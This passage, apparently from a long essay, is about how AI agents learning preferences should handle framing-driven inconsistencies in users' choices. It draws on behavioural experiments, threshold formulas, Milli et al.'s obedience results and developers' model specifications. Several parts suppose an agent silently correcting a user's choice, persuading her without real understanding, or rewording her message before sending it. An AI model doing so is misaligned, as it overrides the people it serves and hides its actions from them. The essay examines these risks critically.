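In both the beef and disease experiments, the people whose answers a system would correct were the most inclined to defend those answers. They may have answered as they did because they thought the wording mattered. But they gave these ratings after seeing their own answers, so they may also have been justifying what they had just done.

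### Holding people to principles they accept

The idea of testing a principle by explaining it goes back to Slovic and Tversky (1974), who reasoned that if a principle is rational, people who understand it better should accept it more. They tested the sure-thing principle, that a person should ignore outcomes that are the same whichever option she picks. Savage followed it when he set aside the 89 lottery tickets that paid the same either way. Arguments for the principle did little to persuade Slovic and Tversky's 29 subjects, whose choices were hypothetical. In *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, Humphrey and Kruse (2024) repeated the test with 147 people and real payments, and many still kept to choices that broke the principle.

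In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) obtained a more favorable result by asking about the rules of rational choice first. Their 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates, saw six rules as patterns of colored circles. Transitivity, for example, meant that someone who picks black over gray and gray over white would also pick black over white. For each rule, the subjects decided whether to have it applied to lotteries they had not seen or to make those choices themselves, and the decision could affect their pay. They accepted the rules about 85% of the time, but accepted reversed versions, such as picking white over black in the same example, only about 10% of the time.

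The subjects then chose between lotteries that earlier studies had used to catch people breaking these rules. Those who had accepted a rule were no less likely to break it than those who had not. When someone broke a rule she had accepted, the researchers showed her the rule next to her choices. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online study with 500 people, which covered only one of the six rules, independence. This rule requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to one between B and C at the same odds. The table gives the percentage of conflicts that people handled in each way.

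| Rule the person had accepted and broken | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six real rules, laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Six reversed rules, laboratory | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Reversed independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

In the laboratory, people who revised something mostly sided with the real rules and against the reversed ones. If they had only wanted to please the researchers, they should have followed both kinds equally. Online, 75% of people accepted the real independence rule in the abstract, and only 25% accepted the reversed one. But people who had accepted either rule were about equally likely to change their choices to fit it when they saw it next to those choices.

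Leaving a conflict unresolved is also different from defending it. In another version of the laboratory study, people had to pay $1 to make their own choice, so they accepted more rules and had more conflicts to resolve. They left 33% of the first conflicts unresolved but 65% of the last ones, which suggests that many were just tired.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement, then showed them their answers that conflicted with expected utility theory and let them reconsider. On average, the new answers fit almost all of the theory's axioms better. The researchers treat the new answers as a better measure of what people want than the original ones.

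### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement may arise because some equivalences are easier to see than others. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's rules is simply that someone who picks one lottery over another should do so every time. When people broke this rule, in 79% of cases they changed their choices to follow it, and they never dropped the rule. For independence, which requires thinking through mixtures of gambles, the laboratory figure for changing choices was 34%.

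Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed these data and repeated part of the study with 451 people. They confirmed that people want to follow the rules, but found evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only two of the six. One is transitivity, and the other is that adding a third option should not change the choice between the first two. They found no such evidence for the rule about repeated choices, perhaps because the original study had only seven violations of its reversed version for comparison. They suggest that people may fail to recognize violations of the more demanding rules even when someone points them out. If so, a person who refuses to revise may disagree with the principle or may not have followed the explanation.

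How researchers present a rule also seems to matter. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, argue that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favored the rules. The reversed rules may have made the real ones look more sensible, and the display didn't suggest why anyone might want to break the real ones. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered revisions only to people who had accepted a rule and then broken it, which left out anyone who had rejected it from the start.

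Herweg and colleagues dropped the reversed rules and let everyone revisit all their choices. Among 237 people in Bonn, mostly students, acceptance of four rules averaged 61%. About a quarter of the response patterns were clear-cut violations. In roughly 70% of these, the person kept breaking the rule and ended up rejecting it; in the rest, they accepted the rule and corrected their choices.

One of the four rules is close to description invariance. Under this rule, if two lotteries offer the same chances of the same prizes, a person should rank both the same way against any third lottery. The first two lotteries below come from the experiment, where a random number from 1 to 100 determined the prize. The last column rearranges A's prizes.

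| Number drawn | A | B | A, rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–18 | €0 | €9 | €9 |
| 19–38 | €30 | €9 | €9 |
| 39–42 | €9 | €0 | €9 |
| 43–80 | €9 | €0 | €0 |
| 81–100 | €0 | €30 | €30 |

A and B each have a 20% chance of paying €30, and A has a slightly better chance of paying €9. But someone who picks A might draw a number above 80 and regret missing B's €30. The rearranged A has the same chances as A but never pays less than B, so a person who fears regret could prefer B to A and the rearranged A to B. The rule treats A and the rearranged A as the same lottery, so it counts these preferences as inconsistent. She could answer that the two are different when B is the alternative.

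Regret probably doesn't explain most of the violations, though. Herweg and colleagues showed some people the prizes lined up in a table and gave others a verbal list, which makes the prizes harder to compare. They found no systematic difference between the groups.

Results also depend on who is answering. *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* (LeBoeuf and Shafir, 2003) used a questionnaire to measure how much people enjoy thinking. High scorers were as susceptible as low scorers to the first description they read, but they were more consistent when they answered both versions. Asking people to justify their choices didn't reduce framing effects either. More thought seems to help mainly when a person has both descriptions.

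However, agreeing with an axiom is not a reliable sign that someone has thought harder about it. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study, people with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the independence axiom as to drop the axiom. People with above-average scores did each about equally often.

### Seeing both descriptions can change what they mean

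Fisher objects to the reflection test itself. Suppose someone first read "made 40%" of a basketball player's shots as "made at least 40%". If she then sees it next to "missed 60%", she will probably notice that the figures add up to 100 and read both as exact. She would then say that the two sentences describe the same performance and that her ratings should have matched. But she would be judging her earlier ratings by an interpretation she didn't have when she made them.

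Fisher suggests that people may have too little access to their own interpretations to notice such a change and mention it. Their answers could then look inconsistent even to them, although each was reasonable when they gave it. She admits that this is speculative and needs testing.

The disease problem shows how much it can matter whether people see one version or both. When Tversky and Kahneman gave each version to a different group, the shares choosing the certain program were 50 percentage points apart. When McKenzie's participants read both versions, the gap was 16 points. The samples and the wording also differed, and some people may have repeated their first answer to be consistent. But some may have read the second version in light of the first, as Fisher suggests.

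A preference learner can partly guard against this by asking the person what each description means to her before showing her the other one. If she first says a description means "at least 40%" and later says it means "exactly 40%", her later verdict doesn't show that her earlier rating was a mistake. The question might change how she reads the sentence, but she would answer it before the comparison could influence her.

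### Accepting an equivalence on the system's word

All of these studies use equivalences that people can check, at least with help. The woman with the box can't check hers by thinking about it. If she compares the rule with the envelope's label and reflects for an hour, she will say they are different, because the box might be empty. If she reflected for three years and did the arithmetic, she would say they are the same. Tversky and Kahneman's test doesn't specify how much reflection counts.

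She can at least look up her digit. A harder case is a box that holds $200 unless it is possible to color every whole number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue so that no three numbers of the same color satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². In 2016, Heule, Kullmann and Marek used a computer to prove that no such coloring exists, although one does exist for the numbers up to 7,824. The box therefore holds $200, like the envelope. She can easily understand the rule, but the proof takes up about 200 terabytes, more than anyone could read in a lifetime, so she has to trust another person or a program for the result.

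It still seems possible for her to recognize this equivalence without understanding why the box and the envelope match. If recognizing an equivalence means knowing that two descriptions are of the same thing, she can learn this from a reliable source that she has good reason to trust, just as people can know their blood type without being able to repeat the test.

Persuasion can make her act as if she recognized the equivalence when she doesn't. Suppose the system tells her that a box is full in such a confident and friendly way that she would have believed it whatever the box held. She now values the box at $200, as she would if she had recognized the equivalence. By Lipman's definition, which depends only on her preferences, she does recognize it. But the system could have sold her an empty box with the same speech, much as the rhetoric-only video raised valuations with hardly any gain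 in understanding. Whether she has recognized the equivalence depends on whether she would have responded differently if it had been false. Nielsen and Rehbeck's reversed rules are a test of this kind. Once their online participants had accepted a rule, they did no better than chance at telling the real one from its reverse.

Part of the reflection test still applies here, because it combines a question of fact with a question of value. The woman may have to leave it to others to determine whether the two descriptions match. But she can say, without seeing any digits, whether she would want to treat the box and the envelope alike if both held $200.

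Independent checks can help with the factual question. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. It can be far shorter than the proof, so experts can inspect it or write their own. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp later checked the coloring proof with a program they had proved correct. A checker can't establish that the formula in the proof matches the rule on the box, so somebody has to compare the two. That comparison is short enough for a person to follow, but an error in it could make a false equivalence look proven.

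A second opinion adds much less if it shares the first one's mistakes. Suppose a person thinks there is an even chance that two descriptions match. A program reports a match for every pair that matches, but also for one in ten pairs that don't. By Bayes' rule, a reported match raises her confidence to about 91%. If a second, equally accurate program with independent errors also reports a match, her confidence rises to 99%. If the second program repeats half of the first one's false alarms, her confidence rises only to about 95%, and if it repeats all of them, it stays at 91%. Two systems that learned from the same data may well share many of their errors.

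She can also test the system on boxes she can open. Suppose nine in ten boxes are full. If she opens ten that the system labeled full and finds $200 in each, this proves little, because ten boxes picked at random would all be full about 35% of the time. She would need 29 full boxes in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Opening boxes labeled *empty* is much more informative, because two such labels would both be correct by luck only 1% of the time. She should choose which boxes to open after the system has labeled them, since a system that had access to her choices in advance could be accurate about only those boxes.

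## What a system can do: obey, correct, explain or ask

Suppose the woman has tested the system's labels and trusts them, and the system has computed that today's box holds $200. She would still take the $190 if nobody told her the digit. The system could follow any of five policies:

- *Obey:* do what she chose.
- *Correct silently:* act on the equivalence and change the record of her values to match, without telling her.
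- *Correct the act only:* act on the equivalence but leave the recorded values alone.
- *Explain:* show her the equivalence and let her choose.
- *Ask when it matters:* keep several readings of her choices open, and ask her only when they lead to different acts.

Only money is at stake with the box, so a harder case is also useful for comparing the policies. A patient with lung cancer has asked a system to book her treatment. Last week one doctor gave her the survival figures for surgery and radiation, and she chose surgery. Yesterday a second doctor presented the same figures as deaths, and she chose radiation. Either doctor may have meant something by the wording.

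| Policy | Box or $190 | Surgery or radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | Takes the $190 | Books radiation, her latest choice |
| Correct silently | Takes the box and records that she cares only about money | Picks a treatment and records that she prefers it |
| Correct the act only | Takes the box and changes nothing in the record | Picks a treatment and changes nothing in the record |
| Explain | Tells her the digit | Shows her both sets of figures together |
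| Ask when it matters | Asks whether she would mind the box if she knew it was full | Asks what she took each doctor to mean |

Obeying costs the woman $10, and she knows what she is getting. Obeying is less neutral for the patient, because she has made two conflicting choices. If the system follows the latest one, her treatment depends on the order of her two appointments.

Silent correction works well for the box if the digit is right and she only wants money. But she never finds out that the system took the box, so she never objects, and even after a thousand boxes the system has no more evidence about whether she would have agreed. In the patient's case, there is no better-informed choice for the system to follow, so it would have to weigh the risks of surgery against the benefits by its own standards.

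Correcting only the act keeps the woman's price of $180, which is still right for boxes whose digits the system can't compute. If the next box depends on the 10^100th digit, a system that had raised her price to $200 would give up $190 for it and lose $10 on average. So it makes sense to take today's box and leave the $180 in place, as long as it was stored as a price for boxes with unknown contents. If the system had instead stored a dislike of digits, leaving the record alone would preserve the mistake. The policy does much less for the patient, because an operation can't be undone as a record can.

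In the box example, the system can explain the equivalence in one sentence. The main drawbacks are that a confident explanation can persuade the person even if she doesn't understand it, and that someone who gets fifty such offers a day probably wanted a system so she wouldn't have to read about digits. In the patient's case, the system can show the figures side by side and also ask each doctor whether the wording was a hint, which the patient can't learn from arithmetic.

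The last policy avoids most of those interruptions. The box is worth $180 to the woman on the preference reading and $200 on the other two. All three readings favor the box over $150 in cash, and all three favor $210 in cash over the box. The system needs to ask only when the cash offer falls between $180 and $200, which was one offer in ten in the earlier calculation. Her answer should also cover later boxes of the same kind. The patient's case is different because the system should talk to her before booking anything, whichever plausible reading is correct. She may have taken a doctor's wording as advice, she may not have noticed that the figures match, or she may have no settled view.

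How well this policy works depends on which readings are on the list. If the system had never considered that someone might dislike such boxes, its readings would agree, and it would take the box without asking.

### When a correction is worth the risk

Let G be what the person gains from a correction if the equivalence is real and she would accept it, and let *q* be the probability of that. Otherwise the correction costs her L. The expected gain is *q*G − (1 − *q*)L, so the system should correct only if

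*q* > L/(G + L)

If the only risk is that she dislikes the box, G and L are both $10 and the threshold is one half, as before. If G is $10 and L is $90, the threshold is 90/100, so the system needs to be more than 90% sure.

A loss of $90 is an average over different failures. She would lose $190 if the box were empty and the equivalent of $10 if it were full but she disliked it. The average is $90 when four in nine failures are empty boxes.

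That average changes with the evidence, so a developer shouldn't treat L as fixed. Suppose the system is 99% sure that the box is full and 90% sure that she would accept a full one. Then *q* is 0.99 × 0.9, or 89.1%, just short of the earlier threshold. But now only about one failure in eleven would be due to an empty box, so the average loss drops to about $26.50 and the threshold to about 73%. The system should therefore take the box.

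The formula also leaves out whether she can undo the correction. If the system tells her that it took the box, and she can swap it for the cash with a dollar's worth of trouble, L is about $1 and the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. This works only if she learns of the correction while the cash is still on offer, so the lower threshold doesn't apply to a silent correction.

The formula also omits the option of asking her. If she answers reliably, the system corrects only when it should, and the expected gain is *q*G. That beats the better of correcting and not correcting by *q*G or (1 − *q*)L, whichever is smaller. With G at $10 and L at $90, asking is worth $5 when *q* is 50%, $9 when *q* is 90% and 90 cents when *q* is 99%. A question therefore helps most when *q* is at the threshold for correcting. If she needs ten seconds to answer, the system should ask in all three cases, unless it has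 many such questions a day.

Finally, she may want to decide for herself. Suppose losing the choice costs her D, even when the system is right. The threshold rises to (L + D)/(G + L). With D at $5, the system has to be more than 95% sure. Once D reaches $10, even certainty is not enough, because the most she can gain is $10.

It's hard to apply any of this to the patient. If she has no settled view, she might accept whichever treatment the system booked, surgery or radiation. Then *q* could be high for both, and a developer who counted her acceptance as a gain could justify "correcting" her in either direction. The formula requires a prior fact about which option serves her better, which is missing here.

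### When disobedience helps

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a version of this problem mathematically. In each round, a human orders a robot to take one of several actions, and the robot may take a different one. An action's reward is a weighted sum of its features, as in Lang and Forré's model. The human knows the weights, but the robot must infer them from the orders. The human makes random mistakes in these orders, which follow the usual noise formula.

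The blindly obedient robot always does what the person says. A second robot estimates the person's weights from all the orders so far and picks the action that is best by that estimate. Milli and colleagues prove that if the second robot uses the average of the weights it considers possible, given the orders, it can expect at least as much reward as the obedient robot in every round. This is because it can always obey, so it departs from an order only when it expects to do better. The best possible robot is fully obedient only if the person never errs.

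In the long run, such a robot follows orders only when they are the best available. The more mistakes the human makes, the more the robot eventually benefits her, but the benefit takes longer because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

All this assumes that the robot has the right model of her, and the gain can disappear if it doesn't. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, robots that were missing some of the features disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than blindly obedient ones.

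The box example shows why missing features cause so much harm. Suppose the woman can have an empty envelope, $190 in cash or the full box, and the robot's model of her preferences has dollars as its only feature. The box is best if dollars have a positive weight, and the empty envelope is best if they have a negative weight. No weight makes the $190 the single best choice, so the robot won't choose the cash, however often she orders it to. The paper has an abstract example with the same structure.

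Giving the robot a second feature, "depends on an obscure digit", would let it account for the woman's order and obey. This follows the paper's advice that too many features are much better than too few, and it protects her if she really does dislike the box. But if she just doesn't know the digit, the robot will learn a dislike she doesn't have. In the simulations, extra features were harmless because the human's mistakes were random, so with enough orders the irrelevant weights shrank to nothing. The woman's refusals all go in the same direction, so more of them would strengthen the false dislike.

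Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is wrong. The robot obeys the first few orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if it had received no other orders. A robot that uses the weights under which the order was most likely should nearly always pass this check. If it often fails, its model is probably missing something the human cares about, so it keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, robots that ran this check did better than those that didn't when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

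They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. This is a sensible default, though the theorems don't cover someone like the woman, whose mistakes come from her beliefs rather than from noise. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a more recent benchmark for robots that refuse orders, cites the paper.

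### Carrying out what the person meant

Software that acts on what people mean, rather than what they literally ask for, goes back at least to 1970, when Warren Teitelman's "Do What I Mean" package corrected programmers' errors by guessing their intentions. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) applied the idea to people who misunderstand what their actions do.

Their system first watches people do tasks whose goals it already knows. It looks for beliefs that, if true, would have made their actions close to the best available. On a new task, it sees which button the person presses, works out where she expects the button to take her, and performs the action that will actually get her there.

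They tested this on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players flew as if gravity were weaker than it was, and often crashed. Their play was best explained by a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did. Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without. The help significantly increased successful landings and reduced crashes.

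They also rated their experience on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the differences in the other two could not. Players evidently felt that the system was doing what they meant. The last row is less reassuring, because the physics of the game had not changed and the system had only adapted to the players' wrong idea of it. They were right about how the game behaved with help, but someone who came to rely on the help might be more confident and no better at flying without it. A system that silently corrects the woman could have the same effect. She would see good results from her orders and have no reason to learn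 about digits, or to notice when the system got an order wrong.

The method depends heavily on extra data and assumptions. Reddy and colleagues point out that several sets of beliefs can explain the same behavior equally well. If a person has only one task, for instance, the system could conclude that she thinks every button leads straight to the goal. They therefore use several tasks (nine landing sites in the game) and, in some experiments, assume that her beliefs are not too far from the truth. Learning goals and beliefs together usually proved too difficult, which fits Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Reddy and colleagues also used small models of belief, with at most seven adjustable numbers for tasks like the game.

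Translating intentions works for Yudkowsky's Fred, who expects his request for box A to get him the diamond, so the system gives him box B. It doesn't help the woman. She correctly expects that taking the cash will get her $190, so translating her intention still leads to taking the cash. Her mistake is about the box she turned down, and a system that considers only the outcome she expected from her choice will not detect it.

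A second use of the same method does apply to the woman's case. Reddy and colleagues simulated a user who was wrong about what the buttons did. Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards from this user's behavior, but it inferred accurate ones once it accounted for the false beliefs. Similarly, a system with an accurate model of the woman's beliefs about the box could infer that she wants money, then compare the options by their actual contents.

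*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each combination of a goal and a belief history after every action a person takes. This is close to what a system would need to consider several interpretations of her behavior. However, the version the paper computes assumes that she knows her environment perfectly, which rules out false beliefs like the woman's. Lang and Forré's model allows for false beliefs, provided the system knows what they are.

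### What developers prescribe

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to obey users and developers unless an instruction falls into a specific category that calls for refusal or a safer answer. To limit accidental harm, the company also wants its models to control side effects, express uncertainty, stay within bounds and give users the information they need to make their own decisions. That last point favors explaining the equivalence to the woman.

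But OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also expects a model acting as an agent to fill in details the user left out, while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. Suppose the woman tells an agent to get her as much money as it can, and later adds that it should take the cash. The agent should obey the second instruction if it is her decision, but if it is only her guess about how to get the most money, the agent could reasonably treat the choice of box or cash as a detail to get right. Her words fit both interpretations, but the rule about details applies only to the second.

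OpenAI ranks instructions by authority and wants models to follow the letter and spirit of the higher-ranking ones when instructions conflict. This ranking determines whose instruction wins when, for example, a developer and a user disagree. It gives less guidance when a user's instruction conflicts with her own reason for giving it.

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz raised a broader worry about an earlier version of the document. He agrees that a system works well only if it follows the spirit of its rules and people's implicit requests. But he thinks this has "unfortunate implications" once systems are capable enough and reason hard enough about the rules' purpose. He thinks a policy of doing what people mean helps, but doubts that it avoids the problem. A system free to act on the spirit of "get me the best deal" can find a justification for almost any correction.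 The threshold rule doesn't remove this danger, because the system itself estimates *q*.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), an earlier constitution relied on explicit principles and guardrails rather than on judgment. Axios also quotes Askell, one of the lead authors, as saying that we like people to look out for us "without being paternalistic", and that telling someone something hard to hear can be a way of caring about them.

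Telling the woman the digit would satisfy both parts of Askell's remark about looking out for people. Taking the box without telling her would look out for her money, but it would also be paternalistic, though only about means. The remark is harder to apply when nobody can reach her, for example if she is asleep and the offer expires in a minute. The agent then can't explain or ask, so it has to choose between looking out for her and leaving her choice alone.

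Microsoft's draft is stricter about control. The company published its 37-page Humanist AI Code of Conduct on September 14, 2026, and intends it to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes the main rules. The code ranks first, followed by the policies of the business that deploys the model and then the user's preferences. Models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must fail at a task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code. They must not hide information from human auditors, and they must tell people about lasting operations before carrying them out. The draft applies only to Microsoft's own MAI models, and the company was not yet using it in training.

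The rule about auditors wouldn't by itself protect the woman from silent correction, because an agent could take the box, write an honest log entry and never tell her. The rule about lasting operations, if taking the box counts as one, would give her a chance to object before the cash was gone, which is the condition under which the threshold fell to 9%. But if the notice read only "accepting box, declining $190," she would probably cancel, since she still thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the box is empty. To be useful, the notice would have to include the digit and go to her, not just to the business that runs the service.

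Microsoft's ranking could also let a business profit from overruling a customer's dislike of risk. A business that sells boxes might instruct its agent to treat every box as worth its average payoff. Under the ranking, that policy would come before the customer's preferences, although Hennis notes that the ranking doesn't change anyone's legal or contractual duties.

### Agents that buy and send

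Agents that spend money and send messages will meet more ordinary versions of such cases. Suppose a user tells her agent to pay no more than $30 a month for some software. The agent finds one plan at $30 a month and another at $350 a year. The yearly plan comes to about $29.17 a month, so it is within her limit and saves $10 a year. But she may have said "a month" because she wants to be able to cancel. An agent that treated the two plans as the same product at different prices would be relying on a spurious equivalence, and if she canceled after three months, she would have paid $350 instead of $90.

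By the threshold rule, G is $10 and L is $260, so the agent would have to be more than 96% sure that she will keep the software for the year. Answering a question would take her a few seconds. If she doesn't answer, the agent should buy the monthly plan, because she can switch from monthly to yearly later but can't easily switch from yearly to monthly. Rules about filling in details and controlling side effects support this approach, but an agent can apply them only if it notices that the length of the commitment matters.

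Messages are harder because their words affect a second person. Suppose the user dictates a note to her manager saying that a team failed at 20 of its 50 projects, and the agent changes this to say that the team succeeded at 30. The agent may be trying to sound constructive, but as in the study of research teams, the new wording could lead the manager to give the team more money. The user might have chosen "failed" as a warning, or she might have given it no thought. The agent can't tell which from the arithmetic, and she can't take the message back once the manager has read it. The agent should show her the new wording before sending it, even if she lets it make small purchases without asking.
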